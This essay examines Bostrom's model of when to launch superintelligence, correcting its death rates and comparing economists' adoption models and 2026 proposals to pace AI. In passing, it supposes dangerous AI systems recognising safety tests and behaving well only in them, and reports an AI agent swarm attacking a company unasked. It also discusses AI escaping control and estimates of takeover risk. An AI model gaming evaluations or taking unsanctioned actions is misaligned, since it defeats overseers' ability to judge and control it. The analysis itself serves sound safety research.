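His calculations assume that everyone receives the longer life, which one commenter doubted. Using the average would hide an unequal distribution. If one person in ten lived for 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, average life expectancy after success would be 176 years. The break-even risk would then be 77%, although no risk would be worth taking for the nine people in ten who gained nothing.

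### Checking the assumed death rate

A constant yearly death rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 years of remaining life, but far fewer people die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of a world population of about 8.2 billion. At 2.5%, about 205 million people would die each year, or more than 560,000 a day.

Both the 40-year average and the lower death rate can be right, because most people are young and their chance of dying rises as they age. Assuming a constant death rate puts too many of their deaths in the next few years. That error doesn't affect the 97% result, which depends only on the total number of years people have left, but it makes a short delay look much deadlier than it would be.

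To correct for this, we can put 0.76% in place of 2.5% in the rule for when to launch. Suppose again that the starting risk is 20%, safety improves by 20% a year, and there is no discounting or change in quality:

| Yearly death rate before AI | Launch threshold | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 9.8% | 3.2 years |
| 0.76% | 3.0% | 8.5 years |

With the lower death rate, the best delay rises from about three years to eight or nine. The longer delay raises life expectancy by about 14% compared with launching immediately, while the three-year delay at the higher death rate raises it by about 4%.

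If safety improves by only 10% a year, the same correction lengthens the delay from eight months to about 11 years. The correction matters less when people discount the future, because a 3% discount rate makes them impatient whatever the death rate is. In the earlier example with 3% discounting and life twice as good after AI, the threshold falls from 14% to about 8.5%, and the best delay when the risk starts at 20% rises from 1.5 to 3.8 years.

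These corrected figures are approximations that work best for short delays. People alive today will grow older during a delay, so their average death rate will rise above 0.76%. Over a decade the increase is modest and would shorten the best delay somewhat, but over several decades 0.76% would be far too low. A more accurate model would use death rates by age, but Bostrom's constant rate clearly makes the case for hurrying look stronger than his own count of deaths supports.

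### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

The most striking objection to the paper starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A critic pointed out that the model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would find the second option horrible, yet someone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

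Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. He built more complicated models because the simple one leaves out how benefits are distributed and how quickly extra years lose value. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technological progress to continue. Egalitarians might object to a lottery that leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, even if everyone faced the same odds beforehand.

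The critic answered that the same comparison applies to the more complicated models, with a lower percentage. For example, if the starting risk is 50% and safety improves by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%. Life expectancy is then 774 years, but about a third of humanity would die in the equivalent deal.

Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress may help justify a government's decision not to stop someone else's project. It is a weaker justification for launching a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone, because whoever launches it imposes that risk on other people, while the patient in the surgery analogy accepts the risk for themselves. Bostrom says his analysis is meant to inform the decision to launch and doesn't settle who should make it.

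### A mistaken entry, and advice that might renew itself

The same critic programmed the model and reported a small error in the paper's table of undiscounted delays. The error is most likely in the row for safety progress of 1% a year, where Bostrom gives 14.3 years for starting risks of both 80% and 95%. His formula gives 14.3 years at 80% but about 31.4 years at 95%. The mistake doesn't change the overall pattern.

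The critic also worried that the launch might never come. If people run the model today and conclude that they should wait three years, those who run it next year will still have an average of 40 years left to live, so they may reach the same conclusion.

The launch date wouldn't keep receding if safety improves as expected. After a year of progress the risk is lower, while the launch threshold stays the same, so the remaining wait shrinks to two years. A new calculation would recommend the same wait again only if the safety research had failed, in which case reconsidering the date would make sense. The date could still slip a little later than the original group would want, though not forever, because people born during the wait count as existing people when someone repeats the calculation. They keep the population's average death rate low, while the original group grows older and more eager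 to launch.

Bostrom himself raises the related danger that the launch could be postponed again and again. People often put off unpleasant things, like a swimmer who keeps delaying getting into cold water. Even without this weakness, delay could continue if the people in charge were always healthy and middle-aged, since each new group might prefer to wait a few more decades. He expects competition to prevent this unless one company, country or international body controls the launch.

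### Leaving out future people

Many critics rejected the paper's moral starting point. One called it "deeply sociopathic" to ignore everyone who might live later, and said that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. The point about earlier generations is partly right. If a medieval king could have taken a gamble with a 1% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 99% chance of killing them all, it would have reduced their expected remaining life to 14 years, so he should have refused under Bostrom's model. But at a 5% chance of success, they could have expected 70 years. If people then had less than that left, he should have accepted under the model, despite a 95% chance of preventing all later history.

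Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, or as one group in a moral parliament, and thinks it is worth finding out what each part implies. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. His critic accepted this, but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste, for example.

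Another commenter defended the paper by arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and others now alive. He cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. This result counts against the claim that most people are committed to the total view. But the model gives future generations no weight, and the study doesn't show that most people do the same.

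Critics also complained that the paper often omits its qualifications. Its abstract begins by comparing superintelligence to surgery, without saying that the comparison holds only for someone who sets future people aside. In the version on his website, Bostrom writes that it becomes "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, while in the forum version he writes "plausible".

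Other commenters wanted the paper to compare AI with other ways of saving people alive today, such as preserving their brains after death until medicine could revive them. If this worked, many deaths during a delay would not be permanent, and waiting would do much less harm. Bostrom agreed that progress in brain preservation or anti-ageing medicine would justify a later launch. But he noted that very few people sign up for preservation, even though current methods might already be good enough, and that research on ageing has been slow.

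Giving future people even a little weight can delay the best launch date considerably. One critic supposed that people alive today would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a starting risk of 20%, safety progress of 20% a year, no discounting and Bostrom's original death rate, accepting that loss moves the best launch date from about three years away to about 11. The probability of catastrophe at launch falls from nearly 10% to less than 2%.

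## Pausing once AI is ready, and learning before launch

The launch dates for people alive today were calculated by assuming that safety improves at the same rate in every year of waiting, whether before or after AI is ready. Bostrom doubts this. Until the system exists, researchers can only study its predecessors and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine the system itself, run it under tight restrictions and use its abilities in their own work. He therefore expects safety to improve fastest just after AI becomes ready. If so, the right approach may be what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying until AI is ready and then pausing for a while before launching it.

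### Two stages with different rates of progress

Bostrom splits the wait into the time until AI is ready and a deliberate pause between readiness and launch. During the pause, progress slows as researchers run out of easy problems. The table shows one set of his assumed rates for a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe when it becomes ready.

| Period of the pause | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the period | Launch if the risk is below |
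|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | about 2% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% | about 9% |
| Next five years | 5% | 8.1% | about 27% |
| Afterwards | 2% | keeps falling slowly | about 43% |

The last column follows from his other assumptions of a 3% discount rate, a life twice as good after AI, and a curvature of 0.26. As in the model with constant progress, slower progress means a higher launch threshold. In this example, the risk stays above the threshold for 1.3 years. Progress then slows to 5% a year, which raises the threshold from 9% to 27%, so the remaining risk of 10.5% is no longer worth waiting to reduce.

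This is why so many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points where progress slows. The next table gives some of Bostrom's results. Each column shows the risk of launching today, which falls at the rate shown until AI is ready and at the same rate during the five-year period within the pause.

| AI is ready | Yearly fall in risk before then | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
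|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | (5% in the later period) | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3 years |
| In 10 years | 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | 10% | none | none | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

If the risk today is only 1%, the best pause is zero in every row. Otherwise, most of the best pauses are short but worthwhile, and they get shorter when researchers have had longer to prepare.

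### When it pays to hurry the first stage

Bostrom then also lets the decision-maker shorten the first stage. Suppose AI would be ready in five years, safety improves by 10% a year until then, and the risk today is 20%. The best plan is to get AI ready immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by about four years. At a starting risk of 80%, hurrying gains nothing, and the best launch date is eight years away. If AI would otherwise take 20 years, hurrying is best at every starting risk he considers, even 99%.

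The table uses a starting risk of 50% to show how much this advice depends on the pause. It gives the expected value of four plans in discounted years of life at today's quality, under Bostrom's assumptions but without curvature, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | No pause | Pause of 1.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI ready now | 32.6 | 46.0 |
| AI ready in 5 years | 39.2 | 44.3 |

Getting AI five years sooner is slightly better if a pause would follow either way, and much worse if there would be no pause. But hurrying can make a pause less likely, for example if companies are racing each other. If a pause would be certain after waiting five years, hurrying is worthwhile only if the chance of a pause after hurrying stays above about 87%.

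Even hurrying's small advantage of 1.7 years depends on Bostrom's overstated death rate. With the corrected rate of 0.76% a year, the plans with a pause are worth 47.1 if AI is ready now and 49.1 if it is ready in five years, so hurrying is worse. At a starting risk of 20%, hurrying is still better by about 6%.

Bostrom thinks the first stage is hard to change, since it depends mostly on technical difficulty and on investment by competing companies. The pause may be more a matter of choice. The leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, and its pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. He finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement agency and is unlikely to become permanent. But he says any lead the front-runner has now is a few months. That might cover the first 3.6 months of the pause. A pause of 1.3 years would probably need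 an agreement with rivals or government action.

### If the death rate changes during the pause

Bostrom fears that systems close to full AI could lead to wars and biological weapons, which would make the pause more dangerous. Medical advances would make it safer, but he thinks a sudden rise in deaths is more likely than a sudden fall, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people.

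If AI is ready now with an 80% risk and later progress is 5% a year, the best pause is 6.3 years at the usual death rate. It falls to 2.6 years if the death rate doubles during the pause. If the death rate instead drops to the level expected after successful AI, the best pause rises to 18 years, or to about 34 years if people also discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%.

Expecting a medical breakthrough could be enough to justify waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch in 50 years, since the wait would carry no more risk of death than ten years does today. One reader complained that Bostrom's paper tests this possibility only in a sensitivity check and doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is over the next few decades. The complaint is fair, because the main results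 depend strongly on ordinary deaths. In his replies, Bostrom suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up work on ageing, which he counted as another reason to pause as late as possible.

### Testing the system before launch

Safety work can both make a system less dangerous and show people how dangerous it is. Bostrom separates these two effects in a model where nobody knows the catastrophe risk when AI becomes ready. The risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work lowers it on the same schedule as before, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth of its value. A system with risk r fails the test with probability r.

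People then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. After a pass, they multiply the probability of each risk level by 1 − r for that level and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. After a fail, they multiply by r instead. If AI is ready today, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when each possible risk has fallen by a fifth:

| Risk when AI became ready | Risk at the first test | Probability before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
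|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 14.3% | 23.6% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 16% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 64% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| 95% | 76% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 14.3% | 5.0% | 28.3% |

In the row for 20%, the risk is now 16%, so a system of this kind passes 84% of the time. The chance of a pass averages 60% across all seven rows. After a pass, this row's probability therefore rises from 14.3% to 14.3% × 0.84/0.60 = 20%.

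Before the test, the average risk across the seven levels is 40%. A pass lowers it to 24% and a fail raises it to 64%. A second pass, after the risk has fallen by another fifth, would lower it to about 13%, compared with 32% if nobody had run any tests. A single test barely distinguishes systems with similar risks, since one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time.

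When tests are available, the best plan is a rule for when to launch rather than a fixed date. Bostrom finds the rule by computer, working backwards from a distant final date in steps of about 18 days. At each step, the program compares the value of launching with the value of waiting for each state of belief. The table compares this rule with the best fixed pause for someone who starts with the same beliefs but runs no tests.

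| AI is ready | Later yearly fall in risk | Average pause, without and with tests | Average risk at launch, without and with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 3.9 and 5.1 years | 22.9% and 20.6% | 3.6% |
| Now | 10% | 6.3 and 4.2 years | 15.4% and 16.9% | 3.0% |
| In 5 years | 10% | 1.5 and 3.0 years | 15.1% and 11.5% | 1.7% |
| In 20 years | 10% | 0.30 and 0.25 years | 4.2% and 4.2% | 0.1% |

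Testing can lengthen or shorten the average pause. In the second row, it raises the average risk at launch because good results allow people to launch sooner, and they value the years gained more than the extra safety of waiting longer. The length of the pause also varies widely with the system's initial risk. In the first row, it averages 1.4 years if that risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

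Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive. Real tests might also show researchers what to fix. But he acknowledges that tests are useless if the people in charge will launch regardless of the results.

### Waiting to find out whether AI is good

Tests are valuable because nobody can undo a launch. This gives people a reason to wait even if waiting doesn't make the AI any safer and launching today looks better than the status quo.

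Suppose there are two periods, and the status quo is worth 1 in each. AI has a 70% chance of being good, worth 5 per period, and a 30% chance of being bad, worth −5 per period. Launching now has an expected value of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 per period, or 4 in total, while never launching is worth 2 in total. People should therefore launch under the sign rule.

Now suppose they would learn by the end of the first period which kind of AI they have. If they wait, they get 1 in the first period. In the second period, they launch if the AI is good and keep the status quo if it is bad, which is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. The total is 4.8, so waiting is better. Waiting loses an expected 1 unit in the first period but gains 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 in the second by avoiding a bad launch. If ten periods remained after the first, the loss would still be 1 and the gain would be 18.

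Waiting is still worthwhile if it exposes a bad AI only some of the time, as long as the chance of exposure is above 56%.

The result changes if people can learn what the AI is like only by using it. Waiting then teaches them nothing, and launching in the second period gives a total of 1 + 2 = 3. Launching now gives 4, so they should launch now. They should also launch now if they could switch a bad AI off, because they would get 2 in the first period and 3.8 in the second, whether or not waiting could also have taught them what the AI is like.

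Sometimes people could try the AI on a small scale first. Suppose they use it permanently in a tenth of the economy and learn from this whether it would be good everywhere. The first period is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. They then extend the AI to the whole economy if it is good, and keep it only in that tenth if it is bad, so the total is about 4.7. That is nearly as good as learning whether the AI is good without using it at all. This approach only works if a bad AI in a tenth of the economy does a tenth of the damage, which is plausible for a bad tutoring program but not for a system that could escape control.

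### Acemoglu and Lensman on learning with time

Economists disagree about how people would learn of AI's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In that case, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back to the old one.

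In the version they calculate, a sector should adopt the new technology when:

Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. μ is the chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, λ is the chance that it arrives in a given year, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The damage is δ times the output of the new technology. The left side is the gain from using the new technology this year. The right side is the chance of getting stuck with it this year, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

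Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without one, the chance that it is still coming falls to 8%, and after 40 years to 3%. Adoption should therefore begin slowly, in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and speed up later. With damages of one to five times output and half of all sectors unable to return to the old technology, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year.

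Adoption takes almost 60 years if the new technology grows at 3.8%. Surprisingly, faster growth justifies slower adoption, because damages grow with the technology. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss growing at 2.6% has a present value of 71 times its current yearly size, compared with 500 times for one growing at 3.8%. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

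The figures of 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken as forecasts for transformative AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses almost nothing in the early years. If it were five times as productive from the start and grew at 2.6%, then under the same formula about half the sectors would adopt it at once and all of them within 14 years. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it can't represent the 10% or 30% growth in the work of Jones and Houlden.

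Private companies would adopt the new technology too early in this model, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since spreading disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. A single tax on all uses can slow adoption but can't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it looks fairly safe.

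### Gans on learning through use

In their model, a disaster arrives on the same date whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, in which learning depends on use. That model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm shows up in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so nobody learns anything if no one uses it.

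Suppose that in each period AI produces a benefit of 1 if everyone uses it, but also does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, people should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below a third. If they can learn whether it is harmful by using it, and can then give it up, they should adopt it everywhere if the chance is below 49%. At 40%, they expect to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.54 in the second, because they will continue only if AI has turned out to be harmless.

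If they can't give it up, learning has a more mixed effect:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best adoption at first, no learning | Best adoption at first, learning through use |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | none | 46% |

Optimists become more cautious, because they may find out that they were wrong while they can still spare part of the economy. Pessimists become bolder, because a limited trial might show that they were wrong too. (These figures come from the welfare expressions in the January 2024 manuscript. Its printed formulas for the best choice contain algebraic slips.)

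Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and buildings, which behave much the same in a trial as in ordinary use, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short trial and change behaviour only once millions of people use it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper in Economic Policy, adds misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends running more small-scale experiments instead of pausing development. He also recommends funding a variety of AI designs so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful.

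The disagreement is over whether evidence accumulates with time or with use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it accumulates with time, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They grant that early adoption might also help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

Gans is probably closer to the truth about harms like misinformation or cheating at school. His model doesn't apply to extinction, because it requires the harm to show up while people can still respond. He says he is writing about harms with recent precedents, such as automation and threats to cybersecurity. People could still learn about a dangerous superintelligence before launch by using weaker systems, or by running the finished one under restrictions, but only if the behaviour they observe is a good guide to what it would do after launch.

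### Whether safety would really improve in a burst

The case for hurrying and then pausing depends on the same condition. Bostrom assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year in the first months after AI is ready and 25% a year after that. He gives reasons to expect risk to fall faster at first, but the rates are illustrative and he offers no measurements to support them. Access to the real system should certainly help, but it is much less clear that a few months of access would remove 30% of the danger.

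Without the burst, hurrying becomes the worse choice. If the risk keeps falling by 10% a year during the pause, then in the earlier example with a 50% starting risk, hurrying and pausing for 1.3 years is worth 35.4 discounted years of life, while letting AI take five years and then pausing is worth 39.5. The result now depends on how long people wait in total, not on how much of the wait comes after AI is ready.

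Bostrom suggests using the AI itself to speed up safety research, which would produce part of the expected burst. A capable system might do years of work in a few months, but researchers would have to check that work because they wouldn't yet trust the system. They could rely less on help from a more dangerous system, so the burst may be weakest when safety research is most needed.

Tests have a similar weakness. In the model, systems behave in tests as they would after launch, so one with a 64% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 64% of its tests. If dangerous systems instead recognised half of the tests and behaved well in them, they would fail only half as often. A pass on the first test would then lower the estimated risk from 40% to 34%, but people who took the result at face value would think it had fallen to 24% and might launch too early.

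An unlaunched system may also not be safe to study. The reader who asked about medicine described the plan, with some disbelief, as building superintelligence as soon as possible and keeping it in a box until it is safe. In Bostrom's model, the danger comes only at launch, so the box never fails. If a 1.3-year pause carried a 10% chance of the same catastrophe, about a third of its gain in the example would be lost.

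## Testing the 2026 proposals to slow AI by a year or two

In the models, a single planner picks the launch date. In 2026, people who work on AI asked for delays ranging from two weeks to an indefinite ban. We can use the models to calculate how much safer AI would have to become for each delay to be worthwhile.

### The proposals

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The blogger Willison reported 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*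 notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The signatories want the option to launch later, but don't yet say that anyone should use it. Even someone who now prefers an early launch has a reason to want that option, since a failed safety test could change their mind.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow down. First, AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, which could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand and control them. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to work on alignment. He wants outside evaluators working inside each company first, then coordination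 among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that includes authoritarian states.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom gives a similar reason for expecting safety to improve fastest once AI is ready, but Amodei thinks today's models are already informative enough.

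Amodei's second essay of the autumn, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The mathematician Häggström quotes the details in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would start with 14 days, as an experiment. Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. He calculated that even if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, and no progress happened during the waits, they would add only 84 days.

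The forecasting group AI Futures Project expects an even smaller effect. Its researcher Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that 14-day waits would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days by three and a half to five months. Holding up a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) for six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. These are medians of very wide ranges, but they suggest that the concrete measures would slow AI by much less than Amodei's year or two.

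Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. His group's scenario "AI 2040: Plan A" includes a pause of a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares want to go much further, with a ban that Bostrom describes as covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They also suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the eventual transition. Those people would first have to be born and grow up, so the delay would presumably last decades.

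### The case against slowing down

Amodei himself makes part of the case for speed. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a delay of a year or two would mean that many more people die, as his father did, shortly before a cure arrives. Barnett and Bostrom make the same argument against longer pauses.

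President Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown for a different reason, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This argument is about who builds AI, and it bears on timing only if a slowdown would change the winner. Alberto reports that China's leader Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline alone doesn't slow AI development.

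Amodei also rejects a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks whether Amodei would still oppose a pause that included every country. Such a pause would mostly remove the worry about authoritarian states. Amodei would then have to rely on the benefits and on his confidence in safety, and neither rules out waiting if another year would make AI much safer.

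### What a one-year delay has to achieve

Suppose successful AI would end all ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived. Delaying it by a year would then result in about 62 million more deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 82 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive. If only deaths among living people count, the delay would therefore save as many lives as it loses if it lowered the risk by 62/82, or about 0.76, percentage points.

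In Bostrom's 2003 paper, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, so a one-year delay is justified if it reduces risk by one ten-millionth of a point. The two moral views therefore differ by a factor of more than seven million in the reduction needed to justify the same delay. Someone who expects the world after AI to be worse than the present one doesn't need any reduction, because under the sign rule the delay itself is a gain.

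The next table applies the sum for living people to the proposals, using Lifland's estimates for the waiting periods.

| Proposal | Delay | Deaths during the delay | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waits | about 4 weeks | 5 million | 0.06 points |
| 60–90 day waits | 3.5 to 5 months | 18–26 million | 0.2–0.3 points |
| Amodei's lower figure | 1 year | 62 million | 0.76 points |
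| Amodei's upper figure | 2 years | 124 million | 1.5 points |

These requirements are slightly too strict, because AI might have killed some of the people who die during the delay. Let d be the share of people who die while the world waits, p the extinction risk of launching now, and s the fall in that risk. Launching now kills an expected share p of humanity. Waiting loses the share d first, and the launch then kills an expected share p − s of everyone else. The two are equal when:

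s = (1 − p) × d / (1 − d)

With a year's delay, d is 0.76%, which gives:

| Extinction risk today | Fall needed from a year's delay | The same fall as a share of today's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% |
| 10% | 0.69 points | 7% |
| 20% | 0.61 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |
| 95% | 0.04 points | 0.04% |

The rate of safety progress needed to justify a year's delay falls steeply as today's risk rises, even though the required reduction in percentage points changes slowly. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should wait a year only if researchers could remove three-quarters of it in that time. At 50%, researchers would need to remove less than a hundredth of it. With the 10% rate of safety progress from the earlier examples, a year's delay is worthwhile if today's risk is above about 7%.

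On this view, even a delay of several decades can make sense for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares. If launching today carried a 95% risk and a third of the people now alive died during the wait, lowering the risk by 2.5 percentage points would be enough to break even.

Counting deaths also ignores the extra year that everyone else gets to live before a possible catastrophe. This matters little unless AI is very dangerous. If success would give people 1,400 years of life, as Bostrom assumes, the extra year outweighs the loss from delay once the risk of catastrophe is above about 91%, so delay is worthwhile for people alive today even if AI never becomes any safer.

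At today's death rate, a year's delay would lose at most 62 million lives. If successful AI prevented only a quarter of deaths in its first year, the required fall would also be a quarter as large. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could keep using today's models even if companies stopped building more powerful ones, and that today's models could already transform medicine. A delay would then lose only the benefits that more powerful systems would have added, though these could still be most of the total if ageing turns out to be too hard for present systems.

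### Two informal estimates

*Guys I might be an e/acc* is a post on the forum LessWrong whose author checked how far they supported a pause. ("E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, a movement that favours faster technological progress.) The post starts from guesses that AGI is 40 years away and has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a ten-year pause would halve that chance. At 60 million deaths a year, 2.4 billion people would die before AGI without a pause, and AGI would kill an expected 800 million more, for a total of 3.2 billion. With the pause, 3 billion would die before AGI and an expected 400 million because of it, for a total of 3.4 billion. The author ended up very weakly against pausing.

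The guess of 40 years doesn't change this result, because the same 2.4 billion deaths appear in both totals. The pause comes out worse because it causes 600 million deaths and prevents 400 million. It lowers the risk by half a percentage point a year, but would need to lower it by about 0.75 points a year to break even.

One commenter questioned the assumption that AGI would end death. If AGI only halved ordinary deaths, about 270 million more people would die in the decade after an earlier launch. Total deaths would then be about 3.47 billion without the pause and 3.4 billion with it, so the pause would lead to slightly fewer.

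Another commenter pointed out that counting deaths instead of years of life has strange results. By that count, a catastrophe that killed everyone today would be better than one that killed everyone in a hundred years, because fewer people would have died in total. The author at first accepted this, then said they had been thinking of a growing population.

The author also deliberately leaves people who would live after AGI out of the tally, and cares only slightly about humanity's survival apart from the deaths of individuals. A moderate concern for survival would reverse the result. The pause lowers extinction risk by five percentage points but causes 200 million extra deaths, so it is worthwhile for anyone who thinks losing humanity's future would be at least as bad as 4 billion deaths, on top of the 8 billion that extinction itself would cause.

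A different calculation, aimed at charitable donors, values one day's delay at about $500 million. Very effective charities can save a life for roughly $10,000, or about 50 cents per day of life gained. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and we round the population up to ten billion, a day's delay adds an expected one billion days of life, worth $500 million at that price.

This leaves out the 90% chance that AI goes well. If success would end ordinary deaths, the same one-day delay leads to an expected 153,000 additional deaths, a loss of about $1.5 billion at $10,000 per life. The loss rises to about $39 billion if each of those people would otherwise have lived another 1,400 years. So the delay looks harmful once we count the benefits of AI.

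But the calculation also leaves out safety progress. If the risk falls by one percentage point a year, a day's delay saves an expected 225,000 lives, more than the 153,000 it loses, so delay is worthwhile again. The price of fifty cents for a day of life is also doubtful, because that is the price at the cheapest charities, and people in rich countries pay far more to extend their lives. In any case, a donor with $500 million would struggle to find a project that reliably delays AI by a day.

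### How likely a catastrophe is, and how much a year would help

Many people have estimated the probability of catastrophe, but their estimates are hard to compare. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026) reports that a researcher who left Anthropic in September put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Anthropic had just raised its rating of the risk that its models misbehave from "very low" to "low", but an expected-utility model needs a numerical probability.

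Paul Christiano, who once led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, gave one of the highest recent estimates of the chance of an AI takeover in a series of lectures. According to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the chance would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees a high risk of a takeover within three years.

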